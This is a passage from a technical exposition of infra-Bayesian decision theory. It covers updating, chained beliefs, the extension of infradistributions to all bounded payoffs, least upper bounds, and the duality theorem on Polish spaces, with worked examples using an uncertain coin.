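If Dᵢ = 0, payoffs inside the event do not affect the worst case under hᵢ. The update of hᵢ alone is then undefined, but the hᵢ term in the numerator is zero because hᵢ is monotone, so the component drops out of the mixture. A person with a broad mixture can therefore keep making decisions as long as her choices still matter under at least one component.

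The weights can depend on g. Suppose she gives even odds to the two-distribution belief above and to a single distribution, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). After she observes "a or b", the ticket on a is worth 0.5 under the single distribution, and the denominator is 0.4, whatever g is. The two-distribution belief has a denominator of 0.4 when g = 0 and 0.8 when g = 1. So when g = 0, the odds stay even and the ticket is worth (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or 0.375. When g = 1, the odds shift to two to one in favour of the two-distribution belief, and the ticket is worth (2 × 0.625 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.583.

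### Updating twice

Suppose she first updates on L with off-event payoff g, then on L′ with off-event payoff g′. The first update subtracts a constant from the values of h and divides by another. Both constants cancel in the second update, which is a ratio of differences. So we only need to follow the payoff function inside h, which becomes

L(L′f + (1−L′)g′) + (1−L)g.

If L and L′ describe sharp events, this function is f where both events occur, g′ where only the first occurs, and g where the first fails. The two updates are therefore equivalent to a single update on both events together, with g and g′ giving the values where either event fails.

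The order of the observations makes no difference if g and g′ are the same function. It can matter if they differ, because an outcome outside both events receives the off-event payoff of whichever observation came first.

### What remains to be done on sets

The functional form makes all of these identities short to prove, but it does not show whether a guessed set is already in standard form. Mixing, pushforward and updating turn convex sets into convex sets, so none of them requires a convex hull. Joining two sets to represent having no odds between them usually does. (For intersections of sets, the functional has the more complicated formula.)

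Updating can require an upper completion. If L takes values strictly between 0 and 1, multiplying a measure by L shrinks its negative part but not the constant that offsets it, so the image can lack some pairs with large negative weights that upper completeness requires. When L describes a sharp event, the image of an upper-complete set is already upper-complete.

Updating an unbounded infradistribution can also require a closure. Let X have two outcomes, x and y, and let

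h(f) = ½f(x) + ½√(f(x)f(y)).

If she observes x and g = 0, the formula gives ½f(x) divided by ½, which is f(x). She is now certain of x, so the updated set must contain the pair with weight 1 on x and constant 0. That pair could come only from a pair in H with weight ½ on x, some weight v on y, and constant 0, which would require v·f(y) ≥ ½√(f(x)f(y)) for every f. When f(x) = 1, this fails for small positive f(y), however large v is. But for every ε > 0, H does contain the pair with weight ½ + ε on x, weight 1/(16ε) on y and constant 0. The images of these pairs converge to the missing pair as ε goes to 0, so taking the closure adds it. If h is Lipschitz, the minimal points lie in a compact set, so no pair can be missing in this way.

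A mixture of infradistributions is already closed, so there is no need to take its closure, but the proof is long when there are infinitely many components. Given a convergent sequence of averages, Appel and Kosoy bound the pairs chosen from each component separately and find a subsequence along which the pairs from every component converge. Some weight may shift to later and later components along this subsequence. They show that the average of the limits exists and that the limit of the averages equals it plus an sa-measure, so the mixture contains the limit of the averages by upper completeness.

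### Chained beliefs

Sometimes a person has a belief h about x and, for each possible x, a belief K(x) about a second outcome y. If f(x,·) denotes the payoff as a function of y with x held fixed, the combined belief has the functional

f ↦ h( x ↦ K(x)(f(x,·)) ).

She first finds the worst-case expectation of the payoff for each x and then treats these values as a payoff function on X.

For example, consider two tosses, each with a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.6, and a bet that pays 1 if they match. The bet's worst-case expectation is 0.3 after a first toss of heads and 0.4 after tails. Using these values as payoffs on the first toss gives a worst-case expectation of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. If the bias of each toss were fixed in advance within the same range, the probability of a match would be at least 0.46. The chained value is lower because the bias of the second toss may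 depend on the result of the first.

For the formula to make sense, the inner value K(x)(f(x,·)) must be a continuous and bounded function of x. To prove continuity, *lbit proofs 3 propositions 19 22* takes a sequence xₙ that converges to x. Replacing f(xₙ,·) by f(x,·) changes the value under K(xₙ) by an amount that tends to zero. The values of f(x,·) under K(xₙ) converge to its value under K(x), which is one of the conditions that Appel and Kosoy impose on K. Boundedness is automatic for payoffs in [0,1], and for larger payoffs it follows from a Lipschitz constant shared by all the K(x).

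In the set form, we pick a pair (m,b) from H and, for each x, a pair from the set of K(x). Integrating the pairs chosen for each x over m gives a measure on pairs of outcomes and a constant, and we add b to the constant. The integral exists only if the chosen pair depends measurably on x and its mass and constant stay bounded. The result matches the functional only if such choices can also come arbitrarily close to the worst case for almost every x at once. In the coin example, the worst choice is a bias of 0.3 after heads and 0.6 after tails, and any choice is measurable because the first toss has only two results.

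## From functions in [0,1] to all bounded functions

The theorem of August 2020 gives a real value only to payoffs between 0 and 1 and assigns −∞ to everything else. This suits utilities that have a worst and a best value, because we can rescale them to fit. It is awkward for probability theory in general, where people also take expectations of quantities outside this range, such as temperatures and debts. In December 2020 Appel and Kosoy published a follow-up in which h assigns a real number to every bounded continuous function. They also extended the theory to non-compact spaces, but X remains compact in this section, so every continuous function on it is bounded. From here on, a payoff function is any continuous function from X to the real numbers.

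### Costs and gains of the larger domain

Appel listed three disadvantages of the change. First, the new functional includes values at payoffs outside [0,1], which a person with utilities in [0,1] never uses. Second, the normalization h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 becomes arbitrary, because 0 and 1 are no longer the worst and best payoffs, as they were in the first theorem. One could just as well require h(−1) = −1, or require h to rise at rate 1 as a small constant is added to the payoff 0. Appel and Kosoy kept the old rule for lack of a better one. Third, their concept of "isotonic" infradistributions works well only for payoffs in [0,1]. This concept is closely tied to proper scoring rules (ways of paying a forecaster so that honest probabilities earn the most).

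The first advantage is that expectations are defined for more functions, as they should be in a generalization of probability theory. The second is that the set form now needs only a-measures. This makes upper completion and minimal points much simpler. It also avoids the problem that the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric matches weak convergence for ordinary measures but not for signed ones.

Appel gave the most weight to the third advantage, that operations on beliefs behave better. The main examples are the least upper bound of two beliefs, joint beliefs built from it, and distances between beliefs. Appel spent a month trying to make these work for payoffs in [0,1] before giving up.

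Appel and Kosoy also considered allowing discontinuous payoffs. With bounded measurable functions, one could update on any measurable event, not just those with continuous indicators. But the sets would then have to contain finitely additive measures, as in Walley's theorem for all bounded gambles. For example, one such measure assigns 0 or 1 to every set of natural numbers, with 0 for every finite set and 1 for the whole set. Appel thought the theory could probably be adapted to such measures if someone needed it, but did not work out how.

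### Upper completion by constants

As before, we can add (m\*,b\*) to any point of a set without lowering a worst case if m\*(f) + b\* ≥ 0 for every payoff function f. This condition is now stricter, because if f is a payoff function then so is c·f for every real c, positive or negative. We therefore need c·m\*(f) + b\* ≥ 0 for all c, which is possible only if m\*(f) = 0. This holds for every f, so m\* is the zero measure. Taking f = 0 gives b\* ≥ 0.

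Appel and Kosoy also considered an intermediate case, where payoffs can be arbitrarily large but not negative. Then c can only be positive, and the condition becomes m\*(f) ≥ 0 for every f ≥ 0, together with b\* ≥ 0. The pairs that satisfy this condition are exactly the a-measures.

| Values a payoff may take | Pairs (m\*,b\*) that never lower a value |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | sa-measures: b\* + m\*⁻(1) ≥ 0 |
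| 0 or more | a-measures: m\* an ordinary measure, b\* ≥ 0 |
| any real number | constants: m\* = 0, b\* ≥ 0 |

Appel recalled that the two of them changed their minds about three times over which upper completion to use.

With the last row as the rule, a set is upper-complete if raising the constant of any of its pairs gives another pair in the set. A minimal point is a pair whose constant cannot be lowered without leaving the set, so each measure in the set belongs to exactly one minimal point. For a probability measure μ, the set used to be (μ,0) plus the cone of sa-measures, and is now the half-line of pairs (μ,b) with b ≥ 0. For the coin with a bias between 0.3 and 0.6, the set consists of one such half-line for each bias in the range. It no longer includes the bias 0.7, which the old set contained with the constant 0.1.

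### Positivity and bounded mass

On a compact space, the new definition of an infradistribution in functional form is a map h from payoff functions to real numbers that is monotone, concave and Lipschitz, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The set is again

H = the set of all (m,b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f.

The proof of the first theorem used two difficult arguments to show that minimal points have no negative weights and have mass at most L, the Lipschitz constant. Both facts now follow in a few lines and hold for every point of H.

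Suppose (m,b) is in H and m(f) < 0 for some f ≥ 0. For every c > 0, monotonicity gives h(cf) ≥ h(0) = 0. Therefore

b ≥ h(cf) − m(cf) ≥ c·|m(f)|,

and the right-hand side grows without limit as c grows. No finite b satisfies this, so m has no negative part. Taking f = 0 gives b ≥ 0, and (m,b) is an a-measure.

For the mass λ of m, we test h on the constant payoff −c. Since h has Lipschitz constant L, h(−c) ≥ −Lc. Membership in H requires −λc + b ≥ h(−c), so

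b ≥ (λ − L)·c for every c > 0.

If λ were greater than L, no finite b would be large enough to keep the affine functional from crossing the graph of h on the larger domain. With payoffs restricted to [0,1], the crossing could lie outside the allowed range.

We need to assume the Lipschitz condition. On the one-point space, let h(t) = t for t ≥ 0 and h(t) = t − t² for t < 0. This function is concave, increasing and normalized, but its slope grows without bound as t → −∞. The corresponding set contains the pair (m, (m−1)²/4) for every m ≥ 1, so the masses are unbounded.

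For a concave h defined on all bounded functions, uniform continuity, the weaker condition in the first theorem, is equivalent to Lipschitz continuity. Uniform continuity implies that steps of some fixed length change h by at most 1, so the average slope of h over long distances is bounded. The slope of a concave function along a line never increases, so its slope at any point lies between its slopes far out in the two directions, and the same bound applies everywhere.

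The set form of the definition has matching conditions. H is a nonempty, closed, convex set of a-measures, upper-complete under adding constants, with a bound on its masses. Normalization requires that H contain a pair with b = 0 and a pair with λ + b = 1, and no pair with λ + b below 1. The first theorem could only require values of b arbitrarily close to 0, since √t has no pair with b = 0. Here the masses are bounded, so H contains a pair that attains the lowest b.

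This form is also convenient for computation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes learning programs whose beliefs consist of a-measures over histories of observations, with no signed measures. Each program picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

### The bent line under the new rule

Let h(t) = min{2t, (1+t)/2} as before, but now for every real t. The least constant for a slope m is the supremum of h(t) − mt. If m > 2, h(t) − mt equals (2−m)t for negative t, which grows without limit as t falls. If m < 1/2, it equals 1/2 + (1/2 − m)t for large t, which grows without limit as t rises. For m between 1/2 and 2, the maximum is (2−m)/3, at the corner t = 1/3.

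The set is therefore a vertical strip over the masses from 1/2 to 2, cut off below by the segment from (1/2,1/2) to (2,0). The old set had the same lower boundary between those masses, but it also extended to the left and right without end, and contained points such as (3,0) and (0,1). The new set excludes (3,0) because the line 3t, which is at least h(t) on [0,1], falls below it at t = −1, where 3t is −3 and h is −2. It excludes (0,1) because the constant line 1 falls below h at t = 2, where h is 1.5.

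The vertical sides of the strip complicate one step in recovering H from h. If a point M lies outside H, Hahn–Banach again gives a continuous linear function of the form m(f) + c·b whose value at M is below its infimum over H. Upper completeness rules out c < 0. If c > 0, dividing by c gives a payoff function that separates M from H. But c can now be 0, and then the separating hyperplane is vertical and doesn't correspond to any payoff function.

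To fix this, we add εb for a small ε > 0. Constants in H are never negative, so this cannot lower the infimum over H, and for small enough ε the value at M stays below that infimum. Dividing by ε then gives the payoff function f/ε, which may be very large. For the point (3,5), whose mass is too great, a vertical line at any mass between 2 and 3 separates it from the strip. Payoffs below −5 exclude this point, but no payoff between 0 and 1 does. At t = −6, for example, 3t + 5 is −13, while h(t) is −12.

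### Different extensions of the same belief

A functional on all payoffs contains more information than its restriction to [0,1]. On the one-point space, the functions t and min{t, 1} are equal for t between 0 and 1, so they count as one infradistribution under the first theorem. On all payoffs they are different infradistributions, because a sure payoff of 5 is worth 5 under t and 1 under min{t, 1}.

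The set for t consists of the pairs (1,b) with b ≥ 0. The minimal points of the set for min{t, 1} are the pairs (m, 1−m) with m from 0 to 1, which form the segment from (1,0) to (0,1). Each is (1,0) plus a multiple of the sa-measure (−1,1). The old rule added such points automatically because they could not affect the result for payoffs up to 1. Under the new rule, whether the set contains them is part of the belief. The function min{t, 2t} also equals t on [0,1], but it doubles every loss, and the minimal points of its set are the pairs (m,0) with m from 1 to 2.

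Appel and Kosoy pointed out that one extension is canonical, the largest one that is still an infradistribution. We can find it from the minimal points of the old set. Take any infradistribution k that extends h from [0,1], and let K be its set. K is a closed convex set of a-measures with the same worst-case expectations on [0,1] as the old set H. By the theorem on minimal points, K must contain every minimal point of H in the old sense. So, for every payoff function f,

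k(f) ≤ the infimum of m(f) + b over the old minimal points of H.

If H is bounded, the right-hand side is an infradistribution that extends h, so it is the largest such extension. For the coin, it is the minimum of the same two averages, applied to payoffs of any size. For the bent line, it continues the two straight pieces in both directions.

Unbounded infradistributions have no extension to all bounded functions. Suppose a concave h equals √t on [0,1]. For any s between 0 and 1, the payoff 0 is a mixture of −1 and s, so concavity gives h(−1) ≤ −1/√s. As s tends to 0, this bound tends to −∞, so h(−1) must be −∞. Moving to the larger domain therefore excludes √t and other unbounded infradistributions.

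### Minima and unions

Suppose a person has two beliefs, h₁ and h₂, and cannot assign odds to them. Her worst-case value for a payoff f is the lower of the two values, min{h₁(f), h₂(f)}. The union H₁ ∪ H₂ gives the same value, since the infimum over a union is the lower of the two infima. The union may not be convex, so the standard set is its closed convex hull, with upper completion if needed. If one belief allows biases from 0.3 to 0.4 and the other from 0.5 to 0.6, the combined belief allows every bias from 0.3 to 0.6.

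The minimum of two concave, monotone functionals is also concave and monotone. It is normalized because both functionals have the same values at 0 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of theirs. On a compact space, the infimum of infinitely many infradistributions is also an infradistribution if they share a Lipschitz bound. Without one, the infimum may not be finite. For example, the functions min{nt, 1} for n = 1, 2, 3, … are all infradistributions on the one-point space, but their values at t = −1 are −1, −2, −3, …. On [0,1] their infimum is t, so this problem does not appear in the setting of the first theorem.

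### Least upper bounds and intersections

Now suppose she accepts both beliefs at once. She wants the least infradistribution whose value is at least both h₁(f) and h₂(f) for every f. Taking the larger of the two values doesn't work in general, because the maximum of two concave functions need not be concave.

If the intersection H₁ ∩ H₂ gives an infradistribution, it is the least upper bound of h₁ and h₂. A pair is in H₁ when its affine functional lies on or above h₁, and similarly for H₂, so the intersection contains exactly the pairs whose affine functionals lie on or above both. A subset's worst-case expectations are at least as high as those of the full set, so the intersection gives an upper bound. Any other upper bound has its set inside the intersection, so it is at least as large.

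The functional form has the more complicated formula:

sup(h₁,h₂)(f) = the supremum of p·h₁(f₁) + (1−p)·h₂(f₂),

where p is between 0 and 1 and f₁ and f₂ are any payoff functions with pf₁ + (1−p)f₂ ≤ f. In other words, she looks for a mixture of two payoffs that never pays more than f on average, and values one part by each belief. Every concave, monotone functional that is at least h₁ and h₂ must give f at least this much. The formula is itself concave and monotone, and setting p to 1 or 0 shows that it is at least h₁ and h₂.

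Most properties here are easier to prove using sets. An intersection of closed, convex, upper-complete sets is closed, convex and upper-complete. Any measure in the intersection belongs to both sets, so its mass is at most the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants. Appel and Kosoy's direct argument from the formula, which lowers f₁ and f₂ by the same constant, gives only the larger Lipschitz constant as a bound. When X is not compact, infradistributions must meet one more condition. Appel and Kosoy needed several pages and a theorem on continuous selections to check it from the formula, but if a set of measures meets the condition, so does every subset of it.

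If two beliefs contradict each other, their intersection is empty, as with the earlier ranges of 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6 for the probability p of heads. A bet that pays 0.45 on tails and loses 0.55 on heads has the average 0.45 − p, which is at least 0.05 under the first belief. The opposite bet has the average p − 0.45, which is at least 0.05 under the second. An equal mixture of the two bets pays nothing in either case, yet the formula gives it a value of at least 0.05. Multiplying the stakes by c raises this bound to 0.05c, so the supremum is infinite. This is the same kind of inconsistency as pricing the heads and tails tickets at 0.7 and 0.4.

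With payoffs restricted to [0,1], contradictions of this kind can go unnoticed. Let h₁ be certainty of heads and h₂ certainty of tails. Their least upper bound on [0,1] is

min{ f(H) + f(T), 1 },

which meets every condition of the first theorem. It values a ticket on heads at 1, a ticket on tails at 1, and the two together at 1. The corresponding set contains the measure with weight 1 on each outcome, which both old sets include by upper completion. To expose the contradiction she would have to bet against an outcome and risk a loss, and no payoff in [0,1] is a loss. Under the new definition, the two sets contain different measures and have no pair in common.

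An intersection can also be nonempty but fail normalization. For t and the bent line, the intersection consists of the pairs in the strip with mass 1, which are (1,b) with b ≥ 1/3. Its functional is t + 1/3, which assigns 1/3 to a payoff of 0. The intersection is an infradistribution only if it contains a pair with b = 0 and a pair with λ + b = 1.

An infinite family has a least upper bound if every finite subfamily does. In that case, any finitely many of the sets share a pair with b = 0 and a pair with λ + b = 1. Within each set, the pairs of each kind form a compact set. Compact sets have a common point whenever any finitely many of them do, so the whole family shares pairs of both kinds. For example, the beliefs that allow coin biases within 1/n of one half, for n = 2, 3, 4, …, have the fair coin as their least upper bound.

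Appel and Kosoy disagreed about the direction of this ordering, a choice that affects only the names. Appel placed larger functionals higher, as domain theory (the study of partial information in computing) does with more informative data. Kosoy preferred to place larger sets higher, so that union is the supremum.

The free product, which is also an intersection, combines a belief about x with a belief about y without assuming anything about how x and y are related. Its set contains every pair (m,b) on joint outcomes for which the marginal of m on x, paired with b, is in the set for x, and likewise for y. Under the chained belief about two tosses of the uncertain coin, a bet that they match had value 0.34. Under the free product its value is 0, because the set includes the joint distribution of two fair tosses that always land opposite ways.

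### Why extension does not preserve minima

Each bounded infradistribution on [0,1] has a largest extension, but extending beliefs and then combining them can give a different result from combining them and then extending the result. Taking largest extensions therefore doesn't always translate the old theory correctly into the new one.

Taking the minimum of two functions on [0,1] and then extending it can give a different result from extending the functions first. The functions t and min{2t, (1+t)/2} are both the largest extensions of their restrictions to [0,1]. On that interval t is never greater than the other function, so their minimum is t, and the largest extension of t has the value 2 at t = 2. If we extend first, the minimum at t = 2 is min{2, 1.5} = 1.5. The results also differ for losses, since at t = −1 extending last gives −1 and extending first gives −2.

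In terms of sets, extending first means taking the union of the half-line above (1,0) and the strip, whose lower corners are (2,0) and (1/2,1/2). Each corner is (1,0) plus an sa-measure, so both are redundant for payoffs in [0,1], and the set for the largest extension of t omits them. The union includes them, and they determine the worst case for payoffs outside [0,1].

Least upper bounds have the same problem. On [0,1] the least upper bound of this pair is the bent line, because it is the larger of the two throughout. For the extensions, the intersection gives t + 1/3, which is not an infradistribution.

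## The theorem on spaces that are not compact

Neither the natural numbers nor the real line is compact, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence in either. So the theorem on compact spaces doesn't cover a belief about how many customers will enter a shop tomorrow, unless someone first sets an upper limit. In their December 2020 follow-up, Appel and Kosoy extended the theorem to Polish spaces.

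A Polish space is a space whose convergent sequences come from some separable and complete metric. Separable means that some countable set has points arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Complete means that a sequence converges whenever its terms get arbitrarily close to one another. The natural numbers, the real line, all compact metric spaces, and the space of probability distributions over any Polish space are Polish. The open interval from 0 to 1 is also Polish. It is not complete in the usual distance, since 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … approaches the missing point 0, but stretching it onto the whole real line and measuring distances there gives a complete metric with the same convergent sequences.

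Continuous functions on a space that is not compact can be unbounded. From here on, a payoff function is a bounded continuous function.

### Updating on an open region

Polish spaces also make updating easier. Let L(x) be the probability that outcome x would produce the observation. The outcomes that remain possible, those with L(x) > 0, form an open set, which is usually not compact even if X is. When Appel and Kosoy worked with compact spaces, they therefore had to add the set's boundary. They don't need to do this with Polish spaces, because an open subset of a Polish space is itself a Polish space.

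Suppose X is the interval from 0 to 1 and L(x) = x. The payoff f(x) = sin(1/x) is continuous for x > 0 but has no limit at 0, so it can't be extended to a continuous payoff function on the region with the boundary point 0 included. But the update formula applies h to Lf + (1−L)g, and Lf = x·sin(1/x) tends to 0 as x does. If we set Lf to 0 at x = 0, then Lf + (1−L)g is continuous on all of X, so f has a value under the updated belief.

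Appel and Kosoy gave a complete metric for the region. They first cap the original distance d at 1, and then use

d(x,y) · min{1/L(x), 1/L(y)} + |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|.

In the example, the points 1/n and 1/(n+1) are more than 1 apart in this metric. A sequence that approaches the boundary is no longer Cauchy.

### A functional without a measure

On the natural numbers, every bounded sequence f(1), f(2), … is a payoff function. A nonprincipal ultrafilter is a collection of sets of natural numbers, which we call "large", that satisfies the following conditions. For every set, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. No finite set is large, the intersection of two large sets is large, and any set that contains a large set is large. The axiom of choice implies that such collections exist. Given such a collection, for each bounded sequence f there is exactly one number c such that, for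 every ε > 0, the set of n with |f(n) − c| < ε is large. Let h(f) be this number. If f converges, h(f) is its ordinary limit.

This h is linear and monotone, with h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, so it has every property that the theorem required on a compact space. But its set H is empty. If (m,b) were in H, then m(cf) + b ≥ c·h(f) would hold for every real c, which is possible only if m(f) = h(f). The payoff that is 1 at a single number n and 0 elsewhere has limit 0, so m would put no weight on any n. Since m is countably additive, it would then be zero, which contradicts m(1) = h(1) = 1. The infimum over the empty set is +∞, so going from h to H and back does not recover h.

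When $X$ is compact, the Riesz theorem gives a measure for every continuous linear functional. Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on $C_b(X)$ Spaces*, points out that the measures on a general Polish space are not the whole dual of the bounded continuous functions, so the usual duality theory for convex functions does not apply.

We can locate the missing weight by adding a point at infinity to the natural numbers, which gives a compact space. Each convergent sequence extends to a continuous function on this space, and h returns that function's value at the added point. On these payoffs, h is therefore the expectation under a measure that puts weight 1 on the added point.

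### A set of measures that is too large

The functional h(f) = inf f(n) describes a person who knows nothing about n, and the duality holds for it. Every probability distribution gives f an average of at least inf f(n), and the point masses δ₁, δ₂, … give averages arbitrarily close to it. So H consists of all pairs (μ,b) with μ a probability distribution and b ≥ 0, and its worst-case expectation is h.

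But the measures in H do not lie in a compact set. For any subsequence of δ₁, δ₂, …, some payoff alternates between 0 and 1 along it. Its averages under these measures alternate too, so the subsequence does not converge weakly.

Some earlier arguments fail without compactness. On the natural numbers, let hₖ(f) be the infimum of f(n) over n ≥ k, which expresses the belief that the outcome is at least k. Any finite number of these beliefs are compatible, which on a compact space would guarantee that the whole family has a least upper bound. Here no outcome is at least k for every k, and the sets for h₁, h₂, … have no pair in common. As k grows, hₖ(f) rises to the lower limit of the sequence f. This limiting functional is concave, monotone, normalized and Lipschitz, but no countably additive measure represents it.

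### Compact almost-support

For a single probability distribution on the real line and any ε > 0, some bounded interval contains all but at most ε of the probability. If two payoff functions agree on that interval, their expectations differ by at most ε times the greatest difference between them.

Appel and Kosoy require the same of h. It has compact almost-support if, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set C_ε such that

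|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε · d(f,f′) whenever f and f′ agree on C_ε,

where d(f,f′) is the greatest difference between f and f′.

Neither of the functionals on the natural numbers satisfies the condition. The compact sets of natural numbers are the finite ones, so let C be any finite set. The ultrafilter limit is 0 for the payoff 0, but 1 for the payoff that is 0 on C and 1 elsewhere. Similarly, inf f(n) is 1 for the payoff 1, but 0 for the payoff that is 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. In each case the two payoffs agree on C and differ by at most 1, so both functionals violate the condition for every ε < 1.

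For an example of a belief that passes, suppose someone tosses the coin with a bias between 0.3 and 0.6 until it lands heads, and let n be the number of tosses. The probability that n exceeds k is at most 0.7ᵏ, whatever the bias. So the set of numbers from 1 to k can serve as C_ε for ε = 0.7ᵏ, and k = 13 is enough for ε = 0.01. If the bias could be any positive number up to 0.6, then for every k some bias would make n exceed k with probability close to 1, and the belief would fail the test in the same way as inf f(n).

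The condition also gives each infradistribution a smallest support. A closed set B is a support of h if h gives the same value to any two payoff functions that agree on B. For the ultrafilter limit, the set of numbers from k upwards is a support for every k. The intersection of these sets is empty, and the empty set can't be a support because any two functions agree on it, so h would give every function the same value. Appel and Kosoy proved that, with compact almost-support, the intersection of all supports is again a support. The main step is to intersect each support in a sequence with C_ε, which makes it compact. Two functions that agree on the intersection of the whole sequence are then nearly equal on the intersection of C_ε with finitely many of the supports.

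### The revised theorem

On a Polish space X, the functional h must still be monotone, concave, normalized and Lipschitz, and Appel and Kosoy add a fifth condition, compact almost-support. The only change to the set form is that the measures m in the pairs (m,b) of H must all lie in some compact set, which replaces the bound on their masses.

The theorem is that the two forms still correspond one to one, by the same formulas as before. In particular, H is the set of all (m,b) with b ≥ F\*(m), where F(f) = −h(−f).

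The new condition on H needs a small correction. Appel and Kosoy's definition places the compact set in the space of probability distributions, but the measures in H can have masses other than 1. For the bent line, the masses range from 1/2 to 2. The compact set should lie in the space of all finite ordinary measures on X, with the topology of weak convergence. Their proof uses this version.

Prokhorov's theorem characterizes the sets of probability distributions that lie in a compact set. They are the tight ones, meaning that for every ε > 0 a single compact subset of X contains all but ε of the weight of every distribution in the set. For ordinary measures of any mass, there are two conditions:

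- some number L is at least as large as the mass of every measure in the set,
- the set is tight.

Delbaen notes that the proof for bounded sets of measures is almost the same as for probability distributions. Bounded mass and tightness are both necessary. The measures nδ₁, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, are tight but have unbounded mass, and the point masses δₙ have bounded mass but are not tight.

The Lipschitz property of h corresponds to the bound on mass, and compact almost-support corresponds to tightness.

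### The proof

We start with H. Monotonicity, concavity, normalization and the Lipschitz property follow as before. To prove compact almost-support, we choose a compact set C that contains all but ε of the weight of every measure m in H. If f and f′ agree on C, then m(f) and m(f′) differ by at most ε·d(f,f′) for every such m, so the two infima also differ by at most that much.

Now start with h, and let (m,b) be in H. The arguments from the compact case still show that m has no negative part and that its mass is at most L, the Lipschitz constant of h. For tightness, let f be a payoff function with values in [0,1] that is 0 on C_ε. For every c > 0, the payoffs −cf and 0 agree on C_ε, so h(−cf) ≥ −εc. Membership in H requires −c·m(f) + b ≥ h(−cf), and hence

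m(f) ≤ ε + b/c for every c > 0.

Letting c grow gives m(f) ≤ ε. This bound applies to the functions min{1, k·(distance from x to C_ε)}, since they have values in [0,1] and are 0 on C_ε. As k grows, they increase to 1 at every point outside C_ε, so by monotone convergence the m-measure of the complement of C_ε is at most ε. The same C_ε works for every pair in H because the bound does not involve b.

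Compactness also guarantees the pairs with b = 0 and λ + b = 1 that normalization requires. Since h(0) = 0, the values of b in H come arbitrarily close to 0, and since the pairs with b ≤ 1 form a compact set, one of them has b = 0. Without tightness, such a pair may not exist. The functional h(f) = inf_n (f(n) + 1/n) on the natural numbers satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, but its set has no pair with b = 0. Such a pair would have to give f(n) = −1/n a value of at least h(f) = 0, but the expectation of f under any probability distribution is negative.

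We still have to check the two round trips. For the one from H to h and back, the argument for compact spaces still works, because the continuous linear functions of a measure under weak convergence are still the maps m ↦ m(f). Appel and Kosoy's proof of the other, from h to H and back, has a gap. It applies the Fenchel–Moreau theorem as if the finite signed measures were the whole dual of the payoff functions, but on the natural numbers the ultrafilter limit is in the dual and is not given by such a measure.

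Compact almost-support lets us restrict the conjugate to measures. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem holds if we take the conjugate over all continuous linear functionals ℓ, including those that no measure represents. So it is enough to show that if ℓ(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f, then ℓ comes from a countably additive measure. The arguments just given for m also show that ℓ is monotone, that ℓ(1) ≤ L, and that ℓ(f) ≤ ε if f has values in [0,1] and is 0 on C_ε.

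Let f₁, f₂, … be payoff functions that decrease to 0 at every point. On a compact set such a sequence converges uniformly, by Dini's theorem, so for any δ > 0 we eventually have fₙ < δ on all of C_ε. Then fₙ is at most δ plus a function that is 0 on C_ε and never exceeds the largest value of f₁. It follows that

ℓ(fₙ) ≤ δL + ε · sup f₁.

Since δ and ε can be as small as we like, ℓ(fₙ) tends to 0. By the Daniell–Stone theorem, a monotone linear functional with this property is integration against a countably additive measure. *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$* (Nendel, 2022) uses the same theorem to identify the measures in a more general duality.

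### Weaker conditions on the functional

Compact almost-support is not necessary for the duality, which also holds for the functional inf f(n). A concave, monotone h is the worst-case expectation of some set of pairs with countably additive measures if and only if h(fₙ) tends to h(f) whenever the payoffs fₙ decrease to f at every point. Nendel and Delbaen work with convex functionals such as F(f) = −h(−f), so the decreasing sequences here correspond to increasing ones in their papers. The functional inf f(n) meets the condition on decreasing sequences, but the ultrafilter limit does not, because the payoff that is 1 from n upwards and 0 before decreases to 0 as n grows, while its ultrafilter limit stays at 1.

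Delbaen's proof adds points to X by placing it inside a compact metric space K. The classical theorem on K gives measures that may have weight outside X. The condition on decreasing sequences then implies that the measures with all their weight on X are enough.

Delbaen proves that h is also continuous along increasing sequences of payoffs if and only if the set of measures m with F\*(m) ≤ t is compact for every number t. If measures represent the functional, these two properties are also equivalent to every payoff function having a pair in H that attains its worst case. For the functional inf f(n), no pair attains the worst case of the payoff 1/n, because the infimum is 0 and every probability distribution gives 1/n a positive average.

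Even this second condition is weaker than Appel and Kosoy's. Consider

h(f) = inf (f(n) + n − 1)

on the natural numbers, which adds a constant of n − 1 to the point mass at n. If payoffs lie between −r and r, outcomes above 2r + 1 never determine the worst case, so a finite set of outcomes is enough. But the finite set depends on r. A loss of c on all outcomes above k lowers the value from 0 to k − c once c exceeds k, and for large c this is nearly the whole loss. So h lacks compact almost-support, and its set contains every point mass δₙ. Nendel's version of the condition allows the compact set to depend on the size of the payoffs, whereas Appel and Kosoy require one compact set for each ε, whatever the stakes.

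### Discontinuous and unbounded payoffs

If Appel and Kosoy had allowed all bounded measurable payoffs, along with finitely additive measures, the ultrafilter limit would be represented by the measure that gives weight 1 to large sets and 0 to the others.

For continuous payoffs, adding a continuity condition keeps countable additivity. Nendel explains why this is harder for bounded measurable payoffs. Continuity along decreasing sequences of payoffs no longer guarantees a countably additive representation, and there is a known functional that meets this condition although no countably additive measure lies above it. Continuity along increasing sequences is strong enough, but it forces all the measures to share a reference measure, so any event with weight zero under the reference measure has weight zero under all of them. This excludes complete ignorance about a point in the interval from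 0 to 1, because the set of measures for that belief includes a point mass at every point, and no finite measure gives positive weight to uncountably many separate points. With continuous payoffs, the same belief is an ordinary infradistribution.

Allowing unbounded continuous payoffs would restrict beliefs in another way. Delbaen proves that if a monotone convex functional is finite at every continuous function on X, it depends only on the function's values on a single compact set. The same holds for a concave h. On the real line, this would exclude even a normal distribution, under which a payoff such as exp(x²) can have an infinite expectation.

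## Special classes on both sides and what they mean

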